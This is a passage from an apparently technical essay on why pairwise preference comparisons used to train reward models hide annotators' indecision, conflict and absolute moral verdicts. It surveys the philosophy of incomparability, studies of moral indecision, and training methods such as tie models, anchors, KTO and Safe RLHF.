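The main reason to think that Protect and Decline are not simply equal is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It applies to the two responses as follows:

1. Protect is neither better nor worse than Decline.
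2. Protect Plus, which adds the phone number of a free legal advice service, is better than Protect.
3. Protect Plus is not better than Decline.
4. So Protect and Decline are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. If two parcels balance on a pair of scales, adding a stamp to one tips the scales. But a phone number is unlikely to settle the question for an annotator torn between protecting the aunt and leaving her alone.

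The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this pattern. Suppose annotators choose Protect Plus over Protect 88 percent of the time, but split evenly between Decline and each version of Protect. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting model gives Decline a score halfway between the two versions. It then predicts that Protect Plus beats Decline 63 percent of the time and that Decline beats Protect 63 percent of the time, although annotators split evenly on both pairs. It also predicts that Protect Plus beats Protect only 75 percent of the time, instead of 88.

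### Is it only vagueness?

Some philosophers reply that one option is better and we don't know which. Slightly improving one option wouldn't settle which is better, because the unknown difference between them could be much larger than the improvement.

Others attribute these cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that Protect is better than Decline, and a phone number may be too small a change to make it true. This explanation is economical because we already accept that words like "bald" are vague. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

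Chang defends parity with a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart, which makes those two comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.

This resembles the ancient puzzle that if removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, then a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's chain relies on the same trick, because "comparable with" is also vague. The objection seems strong to the extent that we can't say where along such a chain comparison becomes possible.

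A developer might give each response a range of scores instead of a single score to avoid the dispute, but then a response that is slightly better than another may not count as better. For example, Protect might run from 3 to 7 and Decline from 4 to 6, with one response counting as better only if its whole range is above the other's whole range. The argument requires that Protect Plus not beat Decline, and with a range of 3.1 to 7.1 it doesn't. But its range also overlaps with Protect's, so it doesn't count as better than Protect either, even though it is. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that no representation by intervals is compatible with parity, and gives a mathematical proof.

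Wlodek Rabinowicz avoids the problem by defining how options compare in terms of which preferences are reasonable. Protect Plus is better than Protect because we are rationally required to prefer it, while Protect and Decline are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. Rabinowicz finds 15 logically possible relations between two options on this approach, whereas a pair of scores allows only three.

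These distinctions affect what a developer should do. An annotator who doesn't know which response is better needs more facts about the aunt, but those facts wouldn't help one who finds the responses equal. If the responses are on a par, Chang would say the chatbot may give either. But a chatbot that revises its drafts could then swap Protect Plus for Decline, and later swap Decline for Protect. Although each swap is permissible, the user ends up with a worse letter than the chatbot first wrote.

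### What an even split can hide

An even split could result from any of these cases or from firm disagreement. Asking the same people again, or slightly improving one response, would distinguish some of these possibilities.

| Why annotators split evenly | The same person, asked again | Protect Plus against Decline |
|---|---|---|
| They find the responses equal and choose at random | Answers vary | Protect Plus wins about as often as it beats Protect |
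| They find the responses incomparable, or don't know which is better, and choose at random | Answers vary | Still about even |
| Half firmly favor each response | Answers stay the same | Still about even |

Neither test distinguishes ignorance from incomparability, or either of these from parity or vagueness. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask annotators why they hesitated. An uneven split doesn't rule out incomparability, since annotators may all break ties in the same way.

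### A third option for self-driving cars

The Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment, asked millions of people which of two groups a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save both. Its results suggested that people want cars to favor the young over the old, women over men, and high-status people over low-status people. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the forced choice had produced some of these preferences.

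In one survey, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered separate questions about how cars should be programmed to treat people of different genders, ages and other features. Some participants had to choose which group to save, while others could also say that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7 percent would save women over men, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of almost 2. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it.

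The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which may have made equal treatment more attractive. In another study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most of the 843 participants still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study, 89.9 percent of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considered personal features.

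In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and their Moral Machine colleagues pointed out that the rewording had reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and be much less appealing.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Preferences for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones stayed strong. The most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint, which they consider consistent with the weak preferences in their original data. The results clearly differed only for social status,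 where users had favored high-status people in their choices but equal treatment on the slider.

Both teams' evidence therefore suggests that forced choices misrepresented people's views on status. Their findings differ on age, since about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Both methods could have biased the answers. The appealing wording may have raised support for equality. Each slider started near the preference estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some users close to that estimate. A slider left at the midpoint is also as ambiguous as an even split.

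The results for gender show how a forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. In the Moral Machine, each pair of accidents differed in several ways, so a slight preference for saving women had little influence. When gender is the only difference, the same preference can decide almost every answer.

Someone who says "treat them equally" may still have a preference. They might feel that a woman's death is slightly worse than a man's but object to a car that acts on that feeling. Paulo and Bigman add that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. For example, a car that ignores gender might still kill more men if more men walk along busy roads at night, whereas a car that had to kill equal numbers of men and women would need to take gender into account. They propose the concept of impartiality instead.

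### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. About half the participants had to choose a patient, and the rest could also answer "flip a coin".

Developers might drop the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient, but neither method reproduced the forced choices.

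| Group and method | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, coin flips dropped | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, coin flips split evenly | 77% |

About 30 percent of the answers in the second group were to flip a coin. If the groups were otherwise alike, and people with a clear preference would have answered the same way in either, a forced choice would have turned about 71 percent of those answers into votes for the more popular patient. So people who would rather flip a coin don't choose at random when they have to pick a patient.

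In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients who need a kidney differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they can flip a coin, most do. The forced choices suggest a strong moral view about one drink a week, when most people think it shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

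In a larger study, the team tested several explanations of when people flip coins. The table shows how many of the 106 participants each explanation fitted best.

| The person flips a coin when... | Participants |
|---|---|
| the patients are similar in value | 29 |
| both patients are attractive choices | 22 |
| the patients are very different in value | 11 |
| neither patient is an attractive choice | 8 |
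| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A general-purpose neural network best matched the answers of another 30 people, and simple baseline models best matched those of the other six. These classifications are rough because the team fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, and the researchers themselves find the third explanation odd. But the results are evidence against the common assumption that people are undecided only when two options are nearly equal.

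The fourth explanation matters most for moral verdicts, even though it fitted few people here. In that model, making both options worse by the same amount makes a coin flip more likely, but it wouldn't affect a forced choice under the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators refuse to choose when both responses are bad enough, their refusals help locate the acceptability threshold.

A coin flip can also be a considered moral choice. Some participants may have thought a lottery was the only fair way to allocate the kidney, and others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision.

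### Asking the same question for two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of these comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analyzed answers from 52 people, who saw each repeated comparison twice per session among dozens of others. They measured stability as the share of times a person gave their own most common answer.

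For three comparisons on which almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer over 99 percent of the time. For three controversial ones, they did so between 86 and 88 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six.

In one controversial comparison, 53 percent of answers favored one patient and 47 percent the other. Respondents' average stability was 86 percent, compared with about 60 percent if everyone had chosen at random, so most of the split came from people with fairly steady, opposing views. A developer who saw only the pooled 53 percent could easily conclude that everyone considered the two patients about equally deserving.

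Haste doesn't seem to explain the unstable answers. On that comparison, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers, and found that the answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores. The scores would be similar if the patients seemed nearly equal, but also if strong considerations on each side cancelled out. A later study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), repeats comparisons within and across sessions, which could help distinguish people who change their minds from people who waver.

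Interviews give a better idea of what this wavering is like. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their kidney decisions. Ten applied thresholds or other nonlinear rules to patients' features, the kind of reasoning that Cousins and colleagues' model is designed to learn. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision, which suggests ignorance. Four changed an opinion during the interview.

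One participant had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney. One patient had a dependent and would live 10 more years, and the other had no dependents and would live 20 more. The participant thought about what 10 years would mean for a child and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." This person was not indifferent, but a forced choice would record only which patient got the kidney.

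### Conflict and indifference

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models such conflicts mathematically. It also reanalyzes the 20 interviews and finds signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. This definition of indecision is broad, and people hedge in ordinary speech too, so the count probably overstates how many interviewees were seriously torn.

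In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight and its own complete ranking of how a system could behave. For each comparison, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option, then calculates the total of the two sums and the difference between them. If the total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference is too small a share of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence.

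Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to protecting the aunt and respecting her independence. Suppose also that a preference is clear only if the total is at least 0.02 and the difference is at least a quarter of the total. The numbers below are invented to fit the example.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
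| Protect or Decline | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
| Protect Plus or Decline | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Protect Plus or Protect | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Prefers Protect Plus |
| "Best wishes" or "Kind regards" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

Flanigan and Si's model reproduces the small-improvement pattern. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' scores, so it predicts the same win rate for Protect Plus against Decline as against Protect. It also predicts an even split both between Protect and Decline and between the two ways of signing off, though the annotator agonizes over the first choice and doesn't care about the second. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of their model, in which both thresholds are zero and each priority is enough on its own to judge every comparison.

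The model describes a person's state of mind, so it can't show whether Protect and Decline are really incomparable. Someone in conflict might later discover that one of them is better.

### Priorities that no single comparison can show

Some priorities concern a pattern of decisions. Someone might find it acceptable for a chatbot to write persuasive letters in family disputes, provided it helps both sides equally well. No single pair of letters shows whether the chatbot meets that standard. Flanigan and Si show that egalitarianism, proportionality (giving each group its proper share) and equal treatment can all concern patterns in this way.

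Their simplest example has two people, Ann and Bea, and two equally valuable goods to hand out. An egalitarian wants each to get one. If we ask only who should get the first good, the answer depends on who will get the second. The egalitarian's reason to give Ann the first good if Bea gets the second is exactly as strong as the reason to give Bea the first if Ann gets the second. These reasons cancel, so egalitarianism has no effect on the answer. The same happens when we ask about the second good.

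Suppose a person gives 90 percent of the weight to equality and 10 percent to helping family, and Ann is a relative. Equality cancels out of every comparison, so the small weight on family decides them all. A standard learner therefore puts all the weight on family and gives both goods to Ann. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the person would score that outcome 0.10 and a fair division 0.95. More data wouldn't help, because Flanigan and Si prove that no learner can recover the weight on equality from comparisons of this kind.

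The proof assumes that people answer each question as if every pattern of other decisions were equally relevant. Someone who remembered giving the first good to Ann might deliberately give the second to Bea. But annotators who judge unrelated prompts without knowing what the chatbot tells other users are close to the situation the proof describes.

### What indecision costs, and what it can save

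Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much value is lost when undecided people are forced to choose. Each simulated person had five priorities, and the learner used the Bradley-Terry model. When undecided, some people tossed a coin, some went by the most important priority that favored one option, and some chose the option most similar to themselves. The table gives the loss as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

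| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, which supports using forced choice if a system makes many low-stakes decisions. The worst cases matter more to anyone who holds an absolute prohibition. The learned weights were also wrong by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error.

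Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for forced choices and 1.8 percent when the learner discarded undecided answers. Forced choices did worse even though, in this test, people resolved every hard case exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. An undecided answer is informative because it shows the evidence is weak or nearly balanced. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about most questions.

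Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent hardly sped up learning, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough for that purpose. But it would not record which of the two a person felt, and that matters to anyone deciding when a chatbot should defer to a human.

Real savings would probably be smaller. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, and the learner chose the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real annotators might report indecision to avoid effort. They also measure losses by comparing choices on a weighted sum of all the priorities. Someone who thinks that protection and independence have no common unit would reject that measure, and Flanigan and Si don't claim that the highest sum is what a person most wants.

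### Refusing the trade

Some people decline to choose because they object to the trade itself. In their 1997 paper "Protected Values," the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used that term for values that people refuse to trade for other goods, such as money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Raz's example of being offered a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks they would be right to reject the comparison. In his view, refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because that would mean people who put money first are acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

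A large enough improvement to one option might settle the hard choice between Protect and Decline, for instance if Protect could also save the aunt from losing her home. A protected value is different, because raising the offer to the spouse might only make it more insulting.

Forced choices handle protected values badly. If only one option violates such a value, nearly everyone who holds the value picks the other option. But the resulting score gap is finite, so enough other benefits can still outweigh the violation.

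The answer is even less useful if both options violate the value. Suppose two responses both plan to get the aunt's signature while she is confused, and one would also leave $1,000 to charity and the other $10,000. An annotator who has to choose will probably pick the larger donation. The reward model then learns that a larger donation improves the plan, but nothing about the annotator's view that no donation could justify it. Choosing a "can't decide" button would also misrepresent the annotator's view, because they have decided against both.

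## Which training methods keep the verdict?

A reward model can learn that an annotator rejected both responses only if the annotator can record that verdict and the training formula uses it. Researchers have proposed several methods for this. Some let annotators report ties or degrees of preference, some set a zero point for the scores, some use a separate label for each response, and one adds a label for incomparable pairs.

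### Ties and degrees

The smallest change is a button for ties. The statisticians Pejaver Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α and reports a tie instead. With d as the gap between two scores, their formulas are

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − d))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(α + d))

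and a tie takes the remaining probability. Roger Davidson's 1970 version keeps the odds of A beating B at e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however common ties are:

P(A beats B) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Here a larger ν means more ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both models into DPO and set them to predict a tie half the time when two responses have equal scores. The models then differ a good deal when the scores are unequal. When the scores are 4.6 apart, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts a tie 2.6 percent of the time, and Davidson's 17 percent.

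Both formulas depend only on the gap between two scores, so a tie can only pull the scores together. If the two honest responses, A and B, both score 4.6, and the threat and the plan to deceive, C and D, both score 0, then A and B tie half the time, and so do C and D. So when all the responses to a prompt tie, the data still don't show whether they are all fine or all forbidden.

Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model keeps the starting model's ratio between two tied responses. A tie between C and D therefore teaches the chatbot to keep the proportion of C to D the same, but not to write either one less often.

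The experiments covered translation and summarization, with no moral data and no human tie labels. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, an automatic metric scored them, and the two with the closest scores counted as a tie. Adding these pairs to the training data, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made ordinary DPO perform worse. The two new versions of DPO could use the ties without that drop in performance.

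Annotators can also report how much better one response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn such answers into a number Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss for a pair is

−Z ln P(A beats B) − (1 − Z) ln P(B beats A)

with the usual Bradley-Terry probabilities. The best-fitting gap for a single label is ln(Z / (1 − Z)), so "slightly better" pulls the gap towards 1.1 and a tie pulls it towards 0. The extra labelling can cost almost nothing. As Liu and colleagues point out, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 already collected four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

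The method assumes that Z equals, on average, the share of people who prefer A, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that response. That share is a poor measure of how much better a response is morally. Everyone might agree that A is slightly better than B because it mentions a lawyer, and the correct label would then be 1, the same as for A over the plan to deceive. Their theory also implies that, with enough data, the loss is the same whether all annotators call two responses equal or half of them firmly prefer each. In their experiments, finer labels improved accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and so did a moderate share of ties, but the labels are still comparisons, so the threshold is still missing.

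### Ratings inside the reward model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes what the reward model outputs. Instead of a single score, the model gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, which it takes from the probabilities a language model assigns to those digits. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher:

P(A beats B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s)

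where the sum runs over all nine ratings. A scale from 1 to 9 looks absolute, but pairs alone don't make it so. Training on C over D pushes C's rating towards 9, although C is a threat.

The paper's remedy is to label each response good, normal or bad, and tie these labels to ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6, and 1 to 3. If annotators mark responses C and D both as bad but prefer C, training keeps both ratings at 3 or below while still placing C above D. For pairs with different labels, the method widens the target ranges, because with the strict ranges, training would stop pushing the two ratings apart once each was in its range.

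This is close to a three-way moral verdict. It takes one label per response, and only part of the data needs labels. In a role-playing test, adding an equal number of unlabelled pairs on general topics to 31,000 labelled examples raised the overall score from 65.4 to 70.2 percent. On a set of 100 good and 100 bad responses picked by experts, the version trained with labels mostly rated the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. Its stated confidence was also closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the version without labels.

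Those labels measured general quality. For the general data, an AI system assigned them and people made simple corrections. The labels lowered accuracy on some benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to labelling errors. Moral labels would need more care, but the output would suit them well because the probabilities for ratings 1 to 3 add up to an estimate of the chance that a response is forbidden, which a developer needs in order to limit that chance. Averaging the nine ratings into one reward, as the researchers do, discards this estimate.

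### A button for rejecting everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option, which lets the annotator reject every response on the screen. They give rejection a score of zero and use the same Gumbel-distributed deviations as the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses,

P(choose A) = e^(r(A)) / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

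Dividing the first probability by the second leaves e^(r(A)), so a response's score is the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose it instead of rejecting everything. The score now has a natural zero, which is the score of a response that annotators would accept half the time if they saw it alone.

The earlier scores for the request about the will, 5, 4, −1 and −3, show what changes.

| Responses shown | Choose the first | Choose the second | Reject both |
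|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| B and C | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| C and D | 26.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, subtracting 6 from every score made no difference. Here it would raise the predicted rejection rate for A and B from 0.5 to 66.5 percent, which a few annotators could show to be wrong. Rho and Lee let the standard for rejection vary with the request, so each prompt has its own zero and a monitor can use the same cutoff for all of them. A cautious developer can raise the cutoff, for example to 4.6, the score at which annotators would accept a response 99 percent of the time.

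The outside-option button adds almost no work, but it doesn't record a verdict on every response. An annotator who chooses B over C has accepted B but revealed little about C. In the earlier count, two yes-or-no verdicts contain 2 bits. A forced choice keeps 0.5 bits, and adding the outside option raises this to 1.3. Adding a tie button as well recovers all 2 bits if annotators judge by verdict alone. A tie then means both responses are acceptable, a rejection means neither is, and choosing one response means it alone is acceptable.

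The formula also handles prohibitions poorly, because adding more forbidden options raises the predicted chance that annotators will accept one. Suppose nine threats each score −1. The formula predicts that annotators will accept a threat 27 percent of the time if they see it alone, but will accept one of the nine 77 percent of the time if they see them all. Someone who rejects threats on principle would reject all nine as readily as one. Rho and Lee acknowledge that the formula is an approximation and that similar options call for a richer model.

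The method was tested on movie reviews. A small language model continued the openings of reviews, and continuations with positive sentiment counted as acceptable. When the system always picked the highest-scoring candidate, drawing more candidates led the reward model to approve more unacceptable continuations. Across 1,000 prompts, it wrongly approved 104 with one candidate per prompt and 210 with 32, because more bad candidates meant more chances for one to get a high score by mistake.

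Rho and Lee raise the cutoff as the number of candidates grows, and stop drawing more once a candidate passes. Drawing up to two batches of 16 reduced the errors from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. If no candidate passes, the system can decline to answer or ask a human.

In this experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and software added exactly the random deviations that the model assumes. No people took part, so the results can't show whether human rejections follow the formula. Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data. If a developer drops half of the rejections, every score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and zero no longer marks the annotators' threshold.

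### Two anchors

Another way to fix the scale is to ask whether each response passes two fixed standards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model close to Thurstone's, in which judgments of a response follow a bell curve with average r and spread s. Including the spread leaves the scale unknown as well as the missing constant, because doubling every r and s doesn't change the predictions.

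The two standards, or anchors, solve this. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be their positions on the scale, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares of judgments that pass each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For the will, the anchors could be "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1. If 84 percent of annotators call letter B acceptable and 50 percent call it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so B has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. Some annotators may regard the veiled threat in C as ordinary bargaining between relatives. If 31 percent call C acceptable and 16 percent call it good, z₁ is −0.5 and z₂ is −1, so C has an average of −1 and a spread of 2. The reward model can then represent both that most annotators reject C and that they disagree about it. A Bradley-Terry model could only represent the disagreement by moving C's score closer to B's.

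Each response in the anchor data needs answers to both questions, though Fang and colleagues found that half of that data was enough to beat nearly all the standard methods. A bell curve can always be fitted perfectly to labels from two standards, so anchor labels alone can't show whether opinion has instead split into two camps. A third standard would provide a check.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. Trained on one of these datasets, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 71.7 percent on RewardBench with Bradley-Terry training and between 78 and 82 percent with anchors. But on a second benchmark, the Bradley-Terry version scored 59.3 percent and one of the anchored versions scored 58.2. When the team used the models to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average led to better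 choices. A cautious developer might do the same to avoid responses that a large minority considers morally forbidden.

But the team set the two anchors in these experiments at fixed percentiles of scores from existing reward models and language models, without using moral standards or human judgments. Passing such an anchor shows only that a response scored higher than, say, the bottom fifth of the data. If most of the data were threats, many threats would pass. The mathematics works equally well with a real standard of acceptability, but someone has to ask people whether each response meets it.

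### Can a refusal mark the zero?

Because a chatbot can usually decline a request, the developer could include a refusal among the candidate responses and treat any response that beats it as acceptable. This method requires no new button in the annotation interface. It also works with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because subtracting the refusal's score from another response's score removes the unknown constant they share.

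The shortcut is sound only if a refusal is exactly on the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and it often isn't. In the labelling scheme for *Safe RLHF*, a refusal to explain how to become a serial killer counts as safe, well inside the acceptable region. A refusal can set the standard too high, since a tactless letter can be worse than no letter and still be permissible. It can also set the standard too low. If the cousin is about to make the aunt sign away her house, refusing to help protect her may be wrong, and a response could be better than the refusal but still unacceptable.

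Where a refusal should rank can also change from one request to the next. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes reward models for legal questions, where a system answers from documents it has retrieved. If the documents don't contain the answer, abstaining ranks above every attempt to answer, which makes it a useful reference point. If they do contain the answer, an attempt ranks above abstaining. This shows only that abstaining was unnecessary, since even a wrong answer can win that comparison.

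A refusal therefore works best as a reference point when declining is known to be permissible, anything worse than declining is forbidden, and the developer always words the refusal the same way. A request for help with a crime may meet these conditions, but a family dispute often won't. An outside option has no wording to keep consistent, but annotators still need to know whether to reject useless responses or only wrong ones.

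### Training on labels instead of pairs

The most direct way to keep a verdict is to train on it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from labels that mark a single response as desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it trains the language model without a separate reward model.

KTO measures how far training has changed the probability of a response y:

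r(y) = ln(current probability of y / starting probability of y)

It then assigns each response a value, where σ(t) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−t)):

- Desirable response: λ_D × σ(β(r(y) − z₀))
- Undesirable response: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r(y)))

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, so training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. A developer can set λ_D and λ_U to weight mistakes on the two labels differently. If λ_D, λ_U and β are all 1 and z₀ is 0.1, doubling the probability of the honest letter B gives it a value of 0.64, and halving the probability of the threat C gives it a value of 0.69.

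KTO differs most clearly from DPO on C and D. Given the pair C over D, DPO makes the threat more likely relative to the plan to deceive. If both are labeled "undesirable", KTO makes both less likely. KTO needs one yes-or-no label per response and no matched pairs.

KTO's reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, which equals the average of r over the current model's own responses. It isn't an acceptability threshold. A response with r above z₀ has become more likely by more than the average amount, but it may still be impermissible. The labels contain the threshold, and the trained chatbot may follow it, but it can't be recovered from z₀. With only two labels, the data also can't record that D is worse than C, or that A is admirable and B merely acceptable.

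In the original experiments, KTO did as well as or better than methods trained on preferences. But good overall results don't show that the labels were verdicts. Rho and Lee point out that work on KTO often treats the "chosen" response from a preference pair as desirable. With a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF, that would teach the model to produce harmful text.

Later work has extended KTO without changing the kind of label. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming, where running the code can supply the labels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) connects it to monitoring by showing that, for a classifier that labels single responses, KTO's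 objective comes close to the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, with less weight on cases where the classifier is already confident. A developer who mainly wants to detect forbidden responses could simply train such a classifier.

### A cost with a sign

*Safe RLHF* combines labels with comparisons. It trains an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model gives each response a number C, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. When annotators judge response w more harmful than response l, the loss is

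−ln σ(C(w) − C(l)) − ln σ(s_w × C(w)) − ln σ(s_l × C(l))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, which has a cost of 0.

In the will example, the labels prevent the shift in scores that pairs allow. If the plan to deceive has a cost score of 3 and the threat has a cost score of 1, the loss for that pair is 0.49. Subtracting 4 from both scores preserves their order but makes both options look safe, and the loss rises to 4.49. The model therefore keeps the verdict that both are forbidden as well as the judgment that the plan to deceive is worse.

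The next step is to maximize helpfulness while keeping cost at or below zero. Ideally this limit would apply to every response, but the researchers found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost plus a safety margin. Under an average limit, responses with negative costs can offset those with positive costs. If the honest suggestion A costs −4 and the threat costs 1, a chatbot could write the threat 80 percent of the time and still average zero. A margin of 2 would lower that share to 40 percent. Because the cost model can classify each response, a developer could instead limit the share of responses with a positive cost.

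In practice the method did far better than this worst case. In tests on safety data with human judges, the share of harmful responses to the team's test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent over three rounds of training. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on cost when the average cost is too high and lowers it when the model is safe enough. Seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and safety. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost also gave a worse balance, which suggests that the comparisons add useful information to the labels.

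The labelling takes a lot of work. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions made annotators agree more often. They agreed 69 percent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 percent about safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

A response can still be "safe" without being permissible. A needless refusal is safe, and so is a letter that breaks a promise but falls into none of the 14 categories. The labels also can't mark a response as "required".

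### Rubrics

Rubric-based rewards, which became popular in 2025 for tasks that software can't check, break the judgment into written criteria. A person or a language model writes a list of questions about a response, a language model answers them, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. For the will, the questions might be whether the letter threatens the aunt, deceives her, mentions independent advice and makes the user's case clearly.

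How well this preserves a verdict depends on the formula. If the formula adds up points, a threatening letter can make up for the threat by being clear and well argued. A better rule for a prohibition is to check for threats and deception first and count the other points only if the letter passes. A and B would pass, with an extra point for A because it mentions a lawyer. C and D would fail, and the answers would record why.

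The legal reward model uses an ordered list of this kind. When the documents contain the answer, its rule compares two responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on whether the documents support them, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. The first criterion on which they differ decides the winner. Its designers then turned these judgments into pairs and discarded the ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. They recorded which criterion decided each pair, so a developer can still distinguish an unsupported answer from an incomplete one. But when the documents don't contain the answer, two responses that both attempt one are tied, so the pair is discarded even though both fail.

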